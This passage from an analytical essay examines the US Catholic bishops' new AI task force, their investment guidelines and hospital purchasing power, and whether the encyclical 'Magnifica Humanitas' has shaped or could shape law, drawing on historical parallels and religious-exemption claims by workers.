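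Cantú reported to the full conference in Baltimore in November. According to the Associated Press's *US Catholic bishops' new AI task force urges regulation and worker protections* (2026), he said the task force would help lobby for "clear guardrails", monitor AI's effects on jobs and advocate for workers. It also hopes to become a clearing house for advice on AI literacy, and the bishops are particularly worried about young people. Cantú admitted that bishops know little about technology, "but we're learning quickly". The bioethicist Charles Camosy, one of the three academic consultants, says he mostly raises concerns about healthcare.

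None of these plans mentions superintelligence. A guardrail could mean a limit on dangerous research, but the bishops' examples are closer to Leo's concerns than to Tegmark's. Bishops will now lobby for AI regulation, but probably not for the regulation that advocates consider most urgent.

The bishops may also be able to influence companies without persuading legislators. In Baltimore they changed their investment guidelines, which other Catholic institutions also use, to exclude companies whose AI fails "to safeguard the dignity of the human person". The wording is nearly as vague as the Rome Call's, and its effect will depend on whether the conference names a company and sells its shares. Catholic hospitals could also put pressure on companies, because they treat more than one in seven American patients each day and buy a lot of software. A hospital group that refused to buy a diagnostic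 system without independent testing would give the seller a reason to change it.

The bishops have moved faster on AI than many of them did on climate change, but so far their activity has been mostly national. A fair comparison would require repeating Danielsen and colleagues' count of diocesan columns for the years after *Magnifica Humanitas*.

### Citation and influence

By early December 2026, the encyclical's supporters had apparently not identified any enacted law or treaty that cites it. Six months is a short time to pass a law and almost no time to negotiate a treaty. Even a citation might be weak evidence of influence, because politicians often quote a pope to promote a bill they already support.

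Father Baggot supported the GUARD Act, a bill to restrict minors' access to AI companions, which its sponsors introduced months before the encyclical. If Congress passed it and a senator quoted Leo in the debate, the quotation would not show that the encyclical changed the outcome, because the bill might well have passed anyway. It would be better evidence if a senator who had opposed the bill changed sides after meeting the bishops and gave their arguments as the reason, or if the bill gained a clause that followed something specific in the encyclical and had no other obvious source.

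Religious teaching can also influence law without being cited. In 1907 the Australian judge Henry Bournes Higgins ruled that a fair wage must keep a worker's family in "frugal comfort", words that also appear in an English translation of *Rerum Novarum*. Higgins was not a Catholic and did not cite the encyclical. He may have borrowed the phrase or absorbed an idea that Leo XIII had helped make common.

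The Paris climate agreement of December 2015 does not cite *Laudato Si'*, although admirers of Francis often credit him with helping to bring it about. He may have encouraged some governments, but the United States and China had announced their emissions targets in November 2014, seven months before the encyclical. Without those two countries, the agreement would have been worth much less.

*Magnifica Humanitas* could affect the law through workers' claims for religious exemptions from using AI. America Magazine's *Anna Rowlands on the ‘Magnifica Humanitas’ debates* (2026) discusses whether workers can use the encyclical this way. US law generally requires employers to accommodate sincere religious beliefs unless this would cause them undue hardship. An employer could argue that the encyclical does not support the claim because Leo did not tell Catholics to avoid AI, but American courts ask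 whether the worker's belief is sincere, not whether the Church requires it. A Catholic nurse who refused to let software rank her patients might therefore win, and her hospital would have to change its practice without new legislation from Congress.
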